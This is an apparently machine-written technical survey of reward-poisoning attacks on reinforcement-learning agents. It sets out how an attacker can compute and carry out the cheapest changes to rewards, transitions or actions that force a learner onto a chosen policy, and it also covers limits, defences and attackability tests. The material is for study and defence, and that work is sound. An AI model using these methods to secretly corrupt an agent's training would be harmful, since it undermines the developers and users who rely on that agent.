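# When it is NP-hard to optimise rewards or policies under constraints set by an attacker, and when it is not

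## The optimisation problems and what NP-hardness means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner takes a series of actions and tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Whoever controls the rewards therefore has considerable control over its behaviour. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards so that the learner settles on a behaviour the attacker has chosen. A designer may also alter them, for example to keep the learner away from dangerous actions. A defender may hold rewards that someone has already tampered with and must decide how far to trust them. Each faces an optimisation problem that contains another, because the learner will optimise whatever rewards it receives. Standard software can solve some of these problems routinely. Others look almost the same, but no efficient method can solve every instance of them unless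 P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

### Policies, scores and occupancy measures

The usual model of the learner's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a starting distribution over the states. A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It is deterministic if it gives exactly one action per state. The score of a policy is its expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ:

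ρ = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₁, a₁) + γ·R(s₂, a₂) + γ²·R(s₃, a₃) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards the learner receives. An optimal policy is one with the highest score.

Grouping the terms of this sum by state and action gives a more useful expression. Let the policy's occupancy measure on state-action pairs, ψ(s, a), be the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. Adding ψ(s, a) over the actions gives the occupancy measure on states, μ(s). The score is the inner product of ψ and the rewards R, ρ = Σ ψ(s, a)·R(s, a).

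A toy MDP from Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), makes this concrete. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move", with γ = 0.9. Suppose the learner starts in A. The scores of two simple policies are:

always stay: ρ = R(A, stay)
always move: ρ = 0.526·R(A, move) + 0.474·R(B, move)

The second policy alternates between the states, and A gets the slightly larger weight, 1/(1 + γ), because the learner visits it first. Both scores are linear in the rewards. The weights depend only on the transitions and the policy, so anyone who changes only the rewards can compute the weights in advance and treat them as constants. Changing the transitions or the behaviour of another agent in the environment also changes the weights.

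"Always stay" never reaches B from A, so its occupancy of B is zero and the rewards in B don't affect its score. This cannot happen in an ergodic MDP, meaning one in which every policy visits every state with positive probability.

A non-negative function ψ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, in every state, the share of time spent there equals (1 − γ) times the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow in from all state-action pairs. These equations are linear in ψ, and Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) use this in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* to search over a defender's policies efficiently.

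### From policy teaching to policy poisoning

The earliest of these problems concerned incentives rather than attacks. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) considered an interested party, such as a teacher with a limited number of gold stars or a firm offering discounts, who wants to change an agent's behaviour but cannot give orders. The interested party adds incentives to the agent's own rewards, within a spending limit, to induce the policy that the interested party values most. Zhang and Parkes proved this problem NP-hard. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) gave a linear program for the narrower task of inducing one particular policy at the least expected cost. The program uses Ng and Russell's result that the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are the solutions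 of a system of linear inequalities. That result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of which reward functions could explain an observed policy. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) also dealt with a single desired policy and tested their methods on a simulated advertising network.

The earliest work on the subject already had both easy and hard versions of the problem. But much of that work addressed a different difficulty. The interested party may not know the agent's rewards and so has to infer them from how the agent responds to incentives.

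Ma and colleagues applied the mathematics to an attack. The attacker edits the rewards in a stored batch of data so that a learner who estimates an MDP from the data and then solves it will arrive at the attacker's target policy. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change either the rewards or the transition probabilities, for learners that maximise average rather than discounted reward.

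Later papers study other variants. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies how to make a learner avoid certain actions without dictating the rest of its policy. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker cannot change the rewards and instead controls a second agent that shares the learner's environment. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) again treats changes to the rewards as incentives, such as the coupons a navigation app might offer to drivers who take little-used roads. Most recently, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies how to test whether an attacker can poison an environment with small changes to the rewards, when rewards and transitions are linear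 in a set of features (a linear MDP).

### The common form

Every one of these problems has something to choose, something to minimise or maximise, and a policy-consistency constraint: a requirement that the learner's optimal or near-optimal policies be a given policy or lie in a given set. Write R̄ for the true reward and R̂ for the altered reward that the learner receives. The near-optimal policies under R̂ are the deterministic policies whose score is less than ε below the best,

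OPT(R̂) = { π : ρ(π, R̂) > max ρ(π′, R̂) − ε },

and the constraint is that OPT(R̂) contain only policies from an allowed set. If the allowed set holds a single target policy π†, this amounts to ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + ε for every other deterministic policy π.

| Problem | Choice | Objective | Policy-consistency constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a target policy | Altered reward R̂ | Minimise the distance from R̄ | The target policy outscores every other policy by ε |
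| Poisoning the dynamics | Transition probabilities | Minimise the distance from the original ones | The target policy outscores every other policy by ε |
| Attackability test in a linear MDP | Parameters of the altered reward | Maximise the margin ε | In every state that the target policy visits, its action beats every other action by ε, while the rewards for its own actions stay as they were |
| Admissible policy teaching | Altered reward R̂ | Minimise the distance from R̄ minus a multiple of the learner's score under R̄ | Every near-optimal policy takes only permitted actions in the states it visits |
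| Value-based policy teaching | Non-negative incentives on states | Maximise the interested party's own value | The agent's policy is optimal under its reward plus the incentives, and the expected payout under that policy stays within a limit |
| Principal-agent reward shaping | Non-negative bonuses on state-action pairs, with a limited total | Maximise the principal's expected return | The agent's policy is optimal under its reward plus the bonuses |
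| Implicit poisoning | Policy of a second agent | Minimise the distance from that agent's default policy | Every near-optimal response of the learner agrees with the target policy in the states visited |

If an attacker only required the target policy to be strictly better than the rest, there would be no smallest attack, because the change could always be made slightly smaller. Ma and colleagues point out that requiring a fixed margin ε solves this problem, though it rules out some slightly smaller changes. The margin also prevents ties between the target policy and the others. Ben-Porat and colleagues use no margin and instead assume that an indifferent agent picks the policy the principal likes best, which they acknowledge loses some generality. An attacker, or a designer who cares about safety, can hardly rely on the agent to break ties this way.

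The constraint for one target policy is very long when written out in full, because there are |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies, or about 95 trillion for 20 states and 5 actions. But most of the constraints in a long list may follow from a few of them, so the length of the list does not show whether the problem is hard.

### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an MDP, the input is mostly the |S|·|A|·|S| transition probabilities. Trying every deterministic policy does not take polynomial time, because each extra state multiplies the number of policies by |A|. Other algorithms can find an optimal policy for a known MDP in polynomial time, so the learner's own task cannot be what makes the problems in the table hard.

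NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. An optimisation problem becomes a yes-or-no question if we ask, for example, whether some attack has cost at most c. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but decades of failure to find a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem are strong evidence that they do.

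To show that a new problem is NP-hard, one gives a reduction, which is an efficient translation of a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. The translation must go in this direction so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly.

The hardness proofs for policy-consistency constraints start from a few classical problems. In exact cover by 3-sets, the input is a finite set and a list of three-element subsets of it. The question is whether some of these subsets together contain every element exactly once. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one alternative hold in every clause. In knapsack, the input is a list of items, each with a weight and a value, and a bag with a weight limit.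 The task is to pick the items of greatest total value that the bag can carry.

A translation from exact cover to knapsack shows how a reduction works. In this example, the elements are 1 to 6 and the subsets are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. Each subset becomes a six-digit number with a 1 in the place of each of its elements: 111000, 001110 and 000111. Each number becomes an item whose weight and value both equal that number, and the bag has a capacity of 111111. With so few items, no digit can carry over into the next, so a selection is worth 111111 only if its subsets cover every element exactly once, as the first and last do here. For longer lists, the same construction works in a larger number base. Writing down the items takes very little time, so a fast algorithm for knapsack would also give a fast algorithm for exact cover.

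NP-hardness concerns exact solutions, and some NP-hard problems are easy to solve approximately. For knapsack, an algorithm that rounds the values can come within 1%, or any other chosen percentage, of the best selection in polynomial time. Hardness of approximation is a stronger property. Proving it requires a reduction that creates a gap: every "yes" instance of the old problem maps to an instance of the new problem with optimal cost at most c, and every "no" instance maps to one with optimal cost above, say, 10c. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 10 of the best cost could then tell the two apart, which would solve the old problem. Banihashem and colleagues prove such a gap for admissible policy teaching by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, and their factor grows with the size of the MDP.

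Both notions are about the worst case. Zhang and Parkes proved their problem NP-hard but still solved instances with 20 states and 5 actions, using a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. An attacker who targets one MDP doesn't need an algorithm that works on every MDP, so a hardness theorem does not show that a particular system is safe.

### Linear and convex programs

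A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Convex programs are more general. The feasible set must contain the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and the function to minimise must be convex, meaning that its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The usual measures of distance between reward functions are convex. If no small step can improve a solution to a convex program, then no other solution is better, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The convex programs that arise here, which minimise an ordinary norm under linear constraints, can also be solved in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

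This is linked to the problems in the table because a policy's score is linear in the rewards. If two reward functions both make a policy beat its rivals by at least ε, so does their average. The reward functions that suit one target policy therefore form a convex set, and finding the attack that changes the rewards least is a convex program, which Ma and colleagues solve to global optimality.

The argument fails when several policies are acceptable. Take a single state with actions a, b and c, where the designer permits a and b but not c, and let ε be 0.1. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 for the three actions are acceptable because a is best by 0.4, and rewards of 0, 1 and 0.6 are acceptable because b is best by the same margin. But their average is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which leads the learner to take c. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*,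 make the same point about a learner's table of action values. If the attacker accepts several actions in a state, the acceptable tables form a union of convex sets that in general is not convex. Non-convexity suggests that a problem may be hard but does not prove it. In the one-state example, the designer can solve one convex program for a and another for b, then keep the better solution. This becomes impractical when many states each have several permitted actions, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

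### Computing an attack and carrying it out

Computation time is only one burden on an attacker. An attacker who alters rewards while the learner is still learning also has to wait for the learner to respond, and each alteration adds to the burden. Rakhsha and colleagues measure this burden by the size of the change to the reward function when the learner plans offline, and by the changes accumulated over time when it learns online.

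The waiting time can still be long when an attack is quick to compute. Zhang and colleagues study a learner that updates a table of action values after every step and explores by occasionally acting at random. One attack against it uses a fixed alteration to the reward for each state-action pair. The attacker can compute these alterations quickly by shifting the optimal action values in favour of the target policy and working out which rewards would produce the shifted values. But the attack works only once the learner has visited the relevant pairs often enough, and with random exploration that can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attack, which uses the learner's current table to steer it towards one target state after another, takes only polynomially many steps. This result requires that the attacker be allowed to make larger alterations, and that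 the number of states in which the attacker wants a particular action grow at most logarithmically with |S|.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues limit the attacker's total budget over T episodes of learning. They call an environment attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly all episodes at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. A convex program decides whether an environment is attackable, so the attacker can find out quickly if an attack would exceed this limit. When an attack problem is NP-hard, by contrast, a low-cost attack may well exist but be hard to find.

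## Forcing one chosen policy by changing rewards

The simplest case is an attacker who has a single target policy π† in mind and can change the rewards but nothing else. The attacker looks for the reward function R that solves

minimise ‖R − R̄‖
subject to ρ(π†, R) ≥ ρ(π, R) + ε for every deterministic policy π other than π†.

The solution is the altered reward R̂. The constraints leave out stochastic policies because π† could not beat every one of them by a fixed margin. A policy that follows π† except for a one-in-a-million chance of taking some other action scores almost exactly the same as π†.

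The transitions stay as they are, so the occupancy measures are constants. Writing ψ† for the occupancy measure of the target policy and ψ for that of a rival, each constraint becomes

Σ [ψ†(s, a) − ψ(s, a)] · R(s, a) ≥ ε,

which is linear in R. The only obstacle is that there are exponentially many such constraints.

### A two-state example

Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the learner starts in a state s0 with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and returns the learner to s0. "Go" gives a reward of 0 and leads to an absorbing state, which the learner can never leave and where its only action gives a reward of 0. Staying forever scores 1 and going scores 0, so without an attack the learner stays. The attacker wants it to go, with a margin of ε = 0.1.

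Call the altered rewards x for "go", y for the absorbing state and z for "stay". A learner that goes spends half of its discounted time on the first step and the other half in the absorbing state, so its score is 0.5x + 0.5y. A learner that stays scores z. There is only one rival policy, hence one constraint:

0.5x + 0.5y − z ≥ 0.1

Under the true rewards (0, 0, 1), the left side is −1, which is 1.1 too low. If the attacker measures changes by Euclidean distance, the smallest sufficient change is perpendicular to the constraint's boundary, so it is a multiple of the coefficient vector (0.5, 0.5, −1). The squared length of that vector is 1.5, so the attacker adds 1.1/1.5 = 0.733 times the vector to the true rewards. This gives x = y = 0.367 and z = 0.267, a distance of 0.898 from the true rewards. Going now scores 0.367 and staying scores 0.267.

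Other measures of cost spread the change differently:

| Measure of cost | x ("go") | y (absorbing state) | z ("stay") | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.898 |
| L1 (sum of the absolute changes) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| L∞ (largest absolute change) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Under L1, the attacker changes only the reward for "stay", because each unit of change there does the most to make the chosen policy optimal. Under L∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker changes all three rewards by the same amount.

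The measure also determines which kind of solver the attacker needs. Minimising the squared Euclidean distance under linear constraints is a convex quadratic program. For L1, the attacker adds a variable u(s, a) for each reward, requires it to be at least R(s, a) − R̄(s, a) and at least R̄(s, a) − R(s, a), and minimises the sum of these variables. For L∞, the attacker uses a single u for all rewards and minimises that. Both are linear programs.

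### Why the neighbour policies suffice

A neighbour policy differs from the target in exactly one state, and π†{s; a} denotes the neighbour that takes action a in state s. There are |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, or 80 for an MDP with 20 states and 5 actions. Rakhsha and colleagues proved for average reward that in an ergodic MDP the target beats every deterministic policy by ε exactly when it beats every neighbour by ε. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) states the same lemma for discounted reward, and the argument carries over as follows.

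Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected discounted return of a learner that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. For any two deterministic policies π and π′,

ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ μ^π′(s) · [Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, π′(s))],

where the sum runs over the states and μ^π′ is the occupancy measure of π′ on states. Each bracket is the loss from taking the action of π′ once and then returning to π, and the weights are the shares of time that a learner following π′ spends in each state.

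If π is the target and π′ a neighbour, every bracket is zero except the one for the state where they differ. Let m(s, a) be the share of time that the neighbour π†{s; a} spends in s, and write Q† for the action values of the target policy. Then

ρ(π†) − ρ(π†{s; a}) = m(s, a) · [Q†(s, π†(s)) − Q†(s, a)].

Suppose the target beats all its neighbours by ε. In an ergodic MDP m(s, a) is positive, so the bracket must also be positive for every state and every action other than the target's. In the general formula comparing the target with any other policy π′, every term is therefore zero or positive. At least one term is positive, because π′ visits every state and differs from the target in at least one. The target is therefore the unique optimal policy.

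The margin of at least ε also holds against any policy that differs from the target in k ≥ 2 states. The target scores higher than such a policy, so if we apply the formula in the other direction, with the action values of the k-state policy and the occupancy measure of the target, at least one bracket must favour the target's action. Switching to that action in that state cannot lower the score, and the new policy differs from the target in only k − 1 states. Repeating this step eventually produces a neighbour of the target that scores at least as much as the original policy. Since the target beats this neighbour by ε, it beats the original policy by at least ε.

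So the attacker can drop all constraints except those for the neighbours. Each remaining constraint requires one neighbour's occupancy measure, which the attacker finds by solving |S| linear equations, so writing down the whole program takes polynomial time. For the Euclidean cost, the program also has exactly one solution in an ergodic MDP, as Banihashem and colleagues note in their work on defences. They use the structure of that solution to infer the true reward from the altered one.

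Ma and colleagues reach a program of similar size by another route. They make the action values variables alongside the rewards, and place the margin on the action values: in every state, the target's action must have a value at least ε above that of any other action. Optimal action values normally satisfy an equation that contains a maximum over the next action, and a maximum is not linear. But the attacker already knows which action will be best in every state, namely the target's, and can write

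Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · Q(s′, π†(s′)),

which is linear in Q and R together. Fixing one target policy thus removes the learner's own optimisation from the problem. An attacker who would accept any of several policies cannot make this substitution, because which action is best then depends on the rewards still to be chosen.

The formula for neighbours makes a score margin of ε equivalent to an action-value margin of ε/m(s, a), so an attacker who requires a score margin needs a large gap in action values wherever the neighbour spends little time. In the two-state example, the learner that stays never leaves s0, so m is 1 and the two formulations are the same.

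### What the cheapest attack costs

In the toy MDP of Ma and colleagues, which has states A and B, staying has a reward of 1 and moving has a reward of 0. They set the target policy to "always move", with a margin of 1 on the action values. The smallest attack swaps the two rewards in both states, which changes four rewards by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of 2. They also applied reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. Shaping lowered all four rewards by 1, which is the same Euclidean distance, but the learner still stays because every policy lost the same amount. The distance between two reward functions is therefore a poor predictor of how differently a learner will behave under them.

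In a larger test, set in a grid world, Ma and colleagues made the learner follow a route they chose instead of its optimal one. The change to the rewards had a Euclidean length of about 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the vector of true rewards.

An attacker can estimate the cost before solving anything. Ma and colleagues define Δ(ε) as the largest amount, over all states, by which the best alternative beats the target's action in the optimal action values of the clean MDP, plus ε (or zero if the result is negative). If the learner's data contain one reward per state-action pair and the attacker cares about the largest single change, the cost of the cheapest attack lies between

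½(1 − γ) · Δ(ε) and ½(1 + γ) · Δ(ε).

In the two-state example, staying has value 2 and going has value 0, so Δ(0.1) is 2.1 and the bounds are 0.525 and 1.575. The true cost is 0.55, close to the lower bound. The bounds become less informative as the discount factor γ increases, because the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 3 here but 199 at γ = 0.99.

The learner averages the recorded rewards for each state-action pair, so to shift an average by some amount, the attacker must shift the records behind it by that amount on average. For a data set of T records, the upper bound on the size of the attacker's change grows in proportion to T under L1 and to √T under Euclidean distance, and does not grow under L∞.

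Rakhsha and colleagues obtain their upper bound from an explicit attack that needs no solver. Suppose that the attacker leaves the rewards for the target's own actions alone. The target's score is then fixed, and the score of the neighbour π†{s; a} depends on only one reward that the attacker can change, R(s, a), with weight m(s, a). Each constraint can be settled separately by lowering that reward by

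χ(s, a) = [ρ(π†{s; a}) − ρ(π†) + ε] / m(s, a),

with both scores taken under the true reward, or by nothing if this is negative. No smaller reduction would do, so among attacks that spare the target's actions this one is the cheapest under every norm considered here. It also shows that in an ergodic MDP an attack always exists, whatever the target policy, as long as rewards may fall without limit. In the two-state example, χ is 1.1 and the attack lowers "stay" to −0.1. That is the best attack under L1, but under Euclidean distance it costs 1.1 where 0.898 would have been enough.

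For average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues bound the cost of the cheapest unrestricted attack by

(α/2) · max χ ≤ ‖R̂ − R̄‖ ≤ ‖χ‖.

The coefficient α measures how little the next state depends on what the learner does. The overlap between two state-action pairs is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities, and α is the smallest overlap between any two pairs. It is 1 if the next state has the same distribution whatever the learner does, and 0 if some two pairs have no possible next state in common. When α is 0, the lower bound on the cost is also 0, as in any MDP where two actions lead with certainty to different next states. For an attack on rewards alone, the bounds in the extended version imply that the factor α/2 can be replaced by ½(1 − γ + γα) if χ is computed with ε = 0. With discounting, the new factor stays positive even when α is 0.

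Both sets of bounds depend mainly on how far the target policy falls short of optimal before the attack. If the target is already nearly optimal, forcing it takes only a small change to the rewards, most of which goes into creating the margin. Because the bounds divide by m(s, a), a score margin requires larger reward changes in states that a deviating learner would rarely visit, since a small change to a rarely collected reward barely affects the score.

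When the learner plans offline, the explicit attack, which leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged, often has to make larger changes than the unrestricted attack. In simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues, the difference could be large. The order reverses when the learner learns online, because it ends up following the target policy nearly all the time. An attacker who altered the rewards for the target's actions then has to alter them again at almost every step, whereas the explicit attack changes rewards only when the learner deviates. If the learner's regret (its total shortfall against the optimal policy) grows like √T over T steps, the explicit attack's expected average change per step, measured in L1, falls like 1/√T. In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations of online learning, the total change made by the unrestricted attack grew linearly with time, while the average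 change made by the explicit attack fell towards zero.

Both programs were quick to solve. On a chain of 100 states, the unrestricted program took 0.83 seconds on average, and the version that leaves rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged took 0.62 seconds. Changing the transitions instead of the rewards took over two and a half minutes, with no guarantee of finding the best solution.

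### States that the target policy never visits

The neighbour lemma used ergodicity to conclude that m(s, a) is positive. Many ordinary environments fail this condition, including any maze with a dead end that a sensible policy avoids. If the target policy never visits some state, a neighbour that differs from it only in that state behaves identically. No choice of rewards can then make the target score ε more than that neighbour, so the original program has no solution.

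Banihashem and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement in their work on admissible policies. The learner's near-optimal policies need only agree with the target in the states that the target visits. This makes the attack possible again, but checking only the target's neighbours is no longer enough. Suppose s0 in the two-state example has a third action, "detour", which pays 0 and leads to a state D, where the learner can collect either 0 forever or 1 forever. The target policy chooses 0 in D but never gets there. Under the rewards found earlier, the target scores 0.367. The neighbour that takes the detour scores 0, but changing both choices, to take the detour and then collect 1 forever, scores 0.5.

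So the attacker has to guard against everything the learner might do after leaving the target's path, and the number of possibilities is again exponential. Banihashem and colleagues point out that the earlier method no longer applies and give an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate solution with a provable guarantee.

The exact problem also has a convex form of moderate size. For each state s that the target visits and each action a other than the target's, consider the best score available to a learner that must take a in s but is free everywhere else. This is the optimal score in an ordinary MDP with one choice removed, and linear programming gives a way to bound it. Let V be any function on the states that satisfies

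V(s′) ≥ R(s′, a′) + γ · Σ P(s′, a′, s″) · V(s″)

for every state s′ and every action a′ still available there. Such a V is never below the learner's true prospects, so (1 − γ) times its average over the starting distribution is at least the best score. The attacker requires this bound to be at most ρ(π†, R) − ε. Nothing is lost by working with a bound, because the optimal values themselves satisfy the inequalities and make it exact.

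All of these conditions are linear in R and V together. The attacker needs a separate V for each combination of s and a. With 20 states and 5 actions, this means at most 1,700 variables and 7,760 inequalities, far more than the 80 constraints needed under ergodicity, but still a routine size for a solver. Ergodicity therefore makes the program smaller, but the program can be solved in polynomial time without it.

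In the example with the detour, the smallest attack now changes the rewards by a Euclidean distance of 0.934 instead of 0.898. It raises x and y to 0.46 and lowers "stay" to 0.36, "detour" to −0.14 and the better reward in D to 0.86. Staying and taking the detour then both score 0.36, exactly 0.1 below the target.

Ma and colleagues' formulation needs no repair, since it applies the margin to action values in every state, visited or not, and they prove that it always has a solution. But the attacker must also change rewards to fix the learner's choices in states it will never reach. In D, for instance, the attacker would have to make collecting 0 look better than collecting 1. The score margin can also be smaller than ε when a deviating learner rarely visits the state where it deviates.

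### Limits on the size of rewards

The explicit attack lowers rewards as far as necessary, but a learner may know that genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1 and discard any others. Keeping rewards within these limits adds two linear inequalities per reward, so the program stays convex and does not take significantly longer to solve. However, the limits can force the attacker to make a larger change. In the two-state example, the Euclidean solution already lies within the limits, but the L1 solution does not. The smallest L1 change rises from 1.1 to 1.2 because the reward for "stay" can fall only to 0, so the attacker has to raise another reward by 0.2.

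Limits can also leave the attacker with no solution. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can falsify the rewards that the learner observes. This attacker may not change the rewards for the target policy's own actions, because doing so would mean falsifying rewards in nearly every episode. The paper proves that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, no such attack succeeds for some MDPs and target policies.

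A small discounted example shows how a lower limit on rewards can make the attack fail. Let γ = 0.5 again, and suppose that the target's action in the starting state gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to an absorbing state that gives 0.1 forever. The other action leads to an absorbing state that gives 1 forever. Each absorbing state has only one action, which is therefore the target's action there, so the attacker cannot change its reward. The attacker can change only the immediate reward for the wrong action. Even lowering it to 0, the minimum allowed, does not offset the later rewards, because a learner that takes this action scores 0.5 while the target scores 0.1. Without the limit, a reward of −1 would bring the learner's score down to 0 and give the target a margin of 0.1.

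The impossibility holds only when both restrictions apply. Suppose the attacker may alter every reward within the interval, and sets the reward to 1 for the target's action in every state and to 0 for all other actions. The target then scores 1, and the neighbour π†{s; a} scores 1 − m(s, a), since it gets reward 0 only in s. In an ergodic MDP the target beats every neighbour by at least the smallest m(s, a), so the attacker can achieve any margin up to that size. An attacker who poisons the rewards once, before an offline learner plans, can accept having to change this many rewards. Against an online learner, the total amount of change keeps growing with the number of episodes.

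Rangi and colleagues also show that an attacker who can change actions as well as rewards can overcome this limit. Whenever the learner chooses an action other than the target's, the attacker secretly substitutes the target's action and reports a reward of 0. The learner's choice then has the same effect on later states as the target's action but earns less reward, so the learner stops choosing it. The attack works for any target policy without knowledge of the MDP, provided that the target's actions have positive average rewards. Against learners whose regret grows like √T over T episodes, the total amount of manipulation also grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Rangi and colleagues also construct cases in which replacing actions alone fails.

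## Large state spaces and several learners: where the problem stays convex

The program for a single learner has one variable for every state-action pair and lets the attacker set each reward separately. Neither works well when a state is, for example, the position and speed of every joint in a robot. The learner may never meet the same state twice, so it describes state-action pairs by a modest number of features and generalises between similar pairs. The attacker then has fewer variables to choose but less freedom, because changing the learner's estimate for one action changes its estimates for others.

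### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the learner plays T episodes of H steps each. Every state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d features, with length at most 1. At step h, the rewards and transition probabilities are

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h
P_h(s, a, s′) = Σ φ_i(s, a) · P_h,i(s′),

where θ_h is a vector of d reward weights, each P_h,i is a probability distribution over next states, and the sum runs over the d features. The learner knows the features but not the weights or the distributions. The expected value of the next state is also linear in the features, so d numbers per step describe all the optimal action values. An MDP with a separate reward for every pair is the special case in which each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

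Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study an attacker who watches the learner and can replace each reward before the learner sees it. The attacker is "white-box", meaning that it knows the features, the reward weights and the transitions. The cost is the sum of all the changes over the T episodes. Their test for whether a cheap attack exists is the program

maximise ε over the altered weights θ†₁, …, θ†_H
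subject to
Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s, a) + ε,
φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h,
‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d.

The first two constraints apply at every step to every state that the target policy visits at that step. The first requires the target's action to beat every other action a by a margin of ε in Q†, the action values under the altered rewards. The second leaves the rewards for the target's own actions unchanged, so the attacker alters nothing while the learner follows the target policy. The third holds the altered weights to the same size limit that the definition of a linear MDP sets for the true weights.

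As in the single-learner program, fixing the target policy makes Q† linear in the altered rewards. Only the limit on the weights is quadratic, and it is convex. With 20 features and 10 steps, the program has 201 variables regardless of the number of states. The number of inequalities still grows with the number of states, so in a continuous environment an attacker can impose only a sample of them.

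The program always has a solution, because the true weights satisfy the last two constraints and ε may be negative. A cheap attack exists if and only if the best margin, ε*, is positive.

### Why the sign of the margin decides

Suppose ε* is positive. Whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker reports the rewards given by θ†. Each deviation then adds at least ε* to the learner's regret, so the number of deviations is at most the total regret divided by ε*. If a learner's regret is 1,000 after a million episodes and ε* is 0.05, it has deviated at most 20,000 times. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so the number of deviations does too, as does the total amount of tampering by the attacker.

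The formula for Q† assumes that a learner returns to the target policy after deviating once, but the learner might do better by deviating again, as in the earlier detour example. As before, the attacker replaces Q†(s, a) with the best value available after the deviation, and the program stays convex. A negative ε* needs no such correction, because better alternatives for the learner only make the attack harder.

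When ε* is negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that at least one no-regret learner resists every attack whose total falsification grows more slowly than T. The learner is a version of LSVI-UCB, which fits action values by least squares, adds a bonus to uncertain ones and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose such an attack succeeded. The learner would follow the target policy in nearly every episode and collect a number of observations proportional to T for each of the target's actions. The average falsification per observation would then shrink to zero, and the learner's estimates for these actions would approach their true values. Since the learner keeps choosing these actions, its estimates must rank them at least as high as the alternatives. The estimates are linear in the features, so they can be converted into weights θ† that satisfy the program with ε ≥ 0, which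 contradicts ε* being negative.

This argument fails only if the attacker falsifies the rewards for the target's own actions in a fixed share of the episodes, by an amount that does not shrink toward zero. That requires a budget that grows linearly with T.

The theorem does not show that every learner resists attack when ε* is negative. The proof also changes LSVI-UCB's regularisation, a term that pulls its estimates towards zero, so that it grows like the square root of the number of episodes instead of staying constant as in the standard algorithm. For ε* = 0, the argument covers only attacks of the kind the program describes.

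The same test agrees with earlier results for tables of rewards. In the example where Rangi and colleagues showed that an attack is impossible, ε* = −0.1. If the attacker may change each reward by at most Δ, the program gives a positive ε* exactly when Δ exceeds a threshold from Zhang and colleagues' work on adaptive attacks.

### How features can protect a learner

In an example with two features, each episode lasts one step and starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The target's actions have features (1, 0) in state 1 and (0, 1) in state 2. The true weights are (0.3, 0.9), so the rewards for these actions are 0.3 and 0.9. State 1 has one other action, with features (0.2, 0.8) and reward 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.78. State 2 has no other action.

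If each reward were a separate number, the attacker could report 0 whenever the learner took the better action in state 1, and the learner would soon stop taking it. With features, the second constraint fixes both weights at their true values, and therefore the reward for the better action at 0.78, so ε* is −0.48. A learner that fits weights to its data repeatedly observes the true 0.3 and 0.9, and a few false zeros hardly change its estimate of 0.78. The attacker has to make the first weight larger than the second, for instance by adding more than 0.6 to the target's reward in state 1 every time the learner collects it. This means adding over 0.3 per episode on average, for as long as learning continues.

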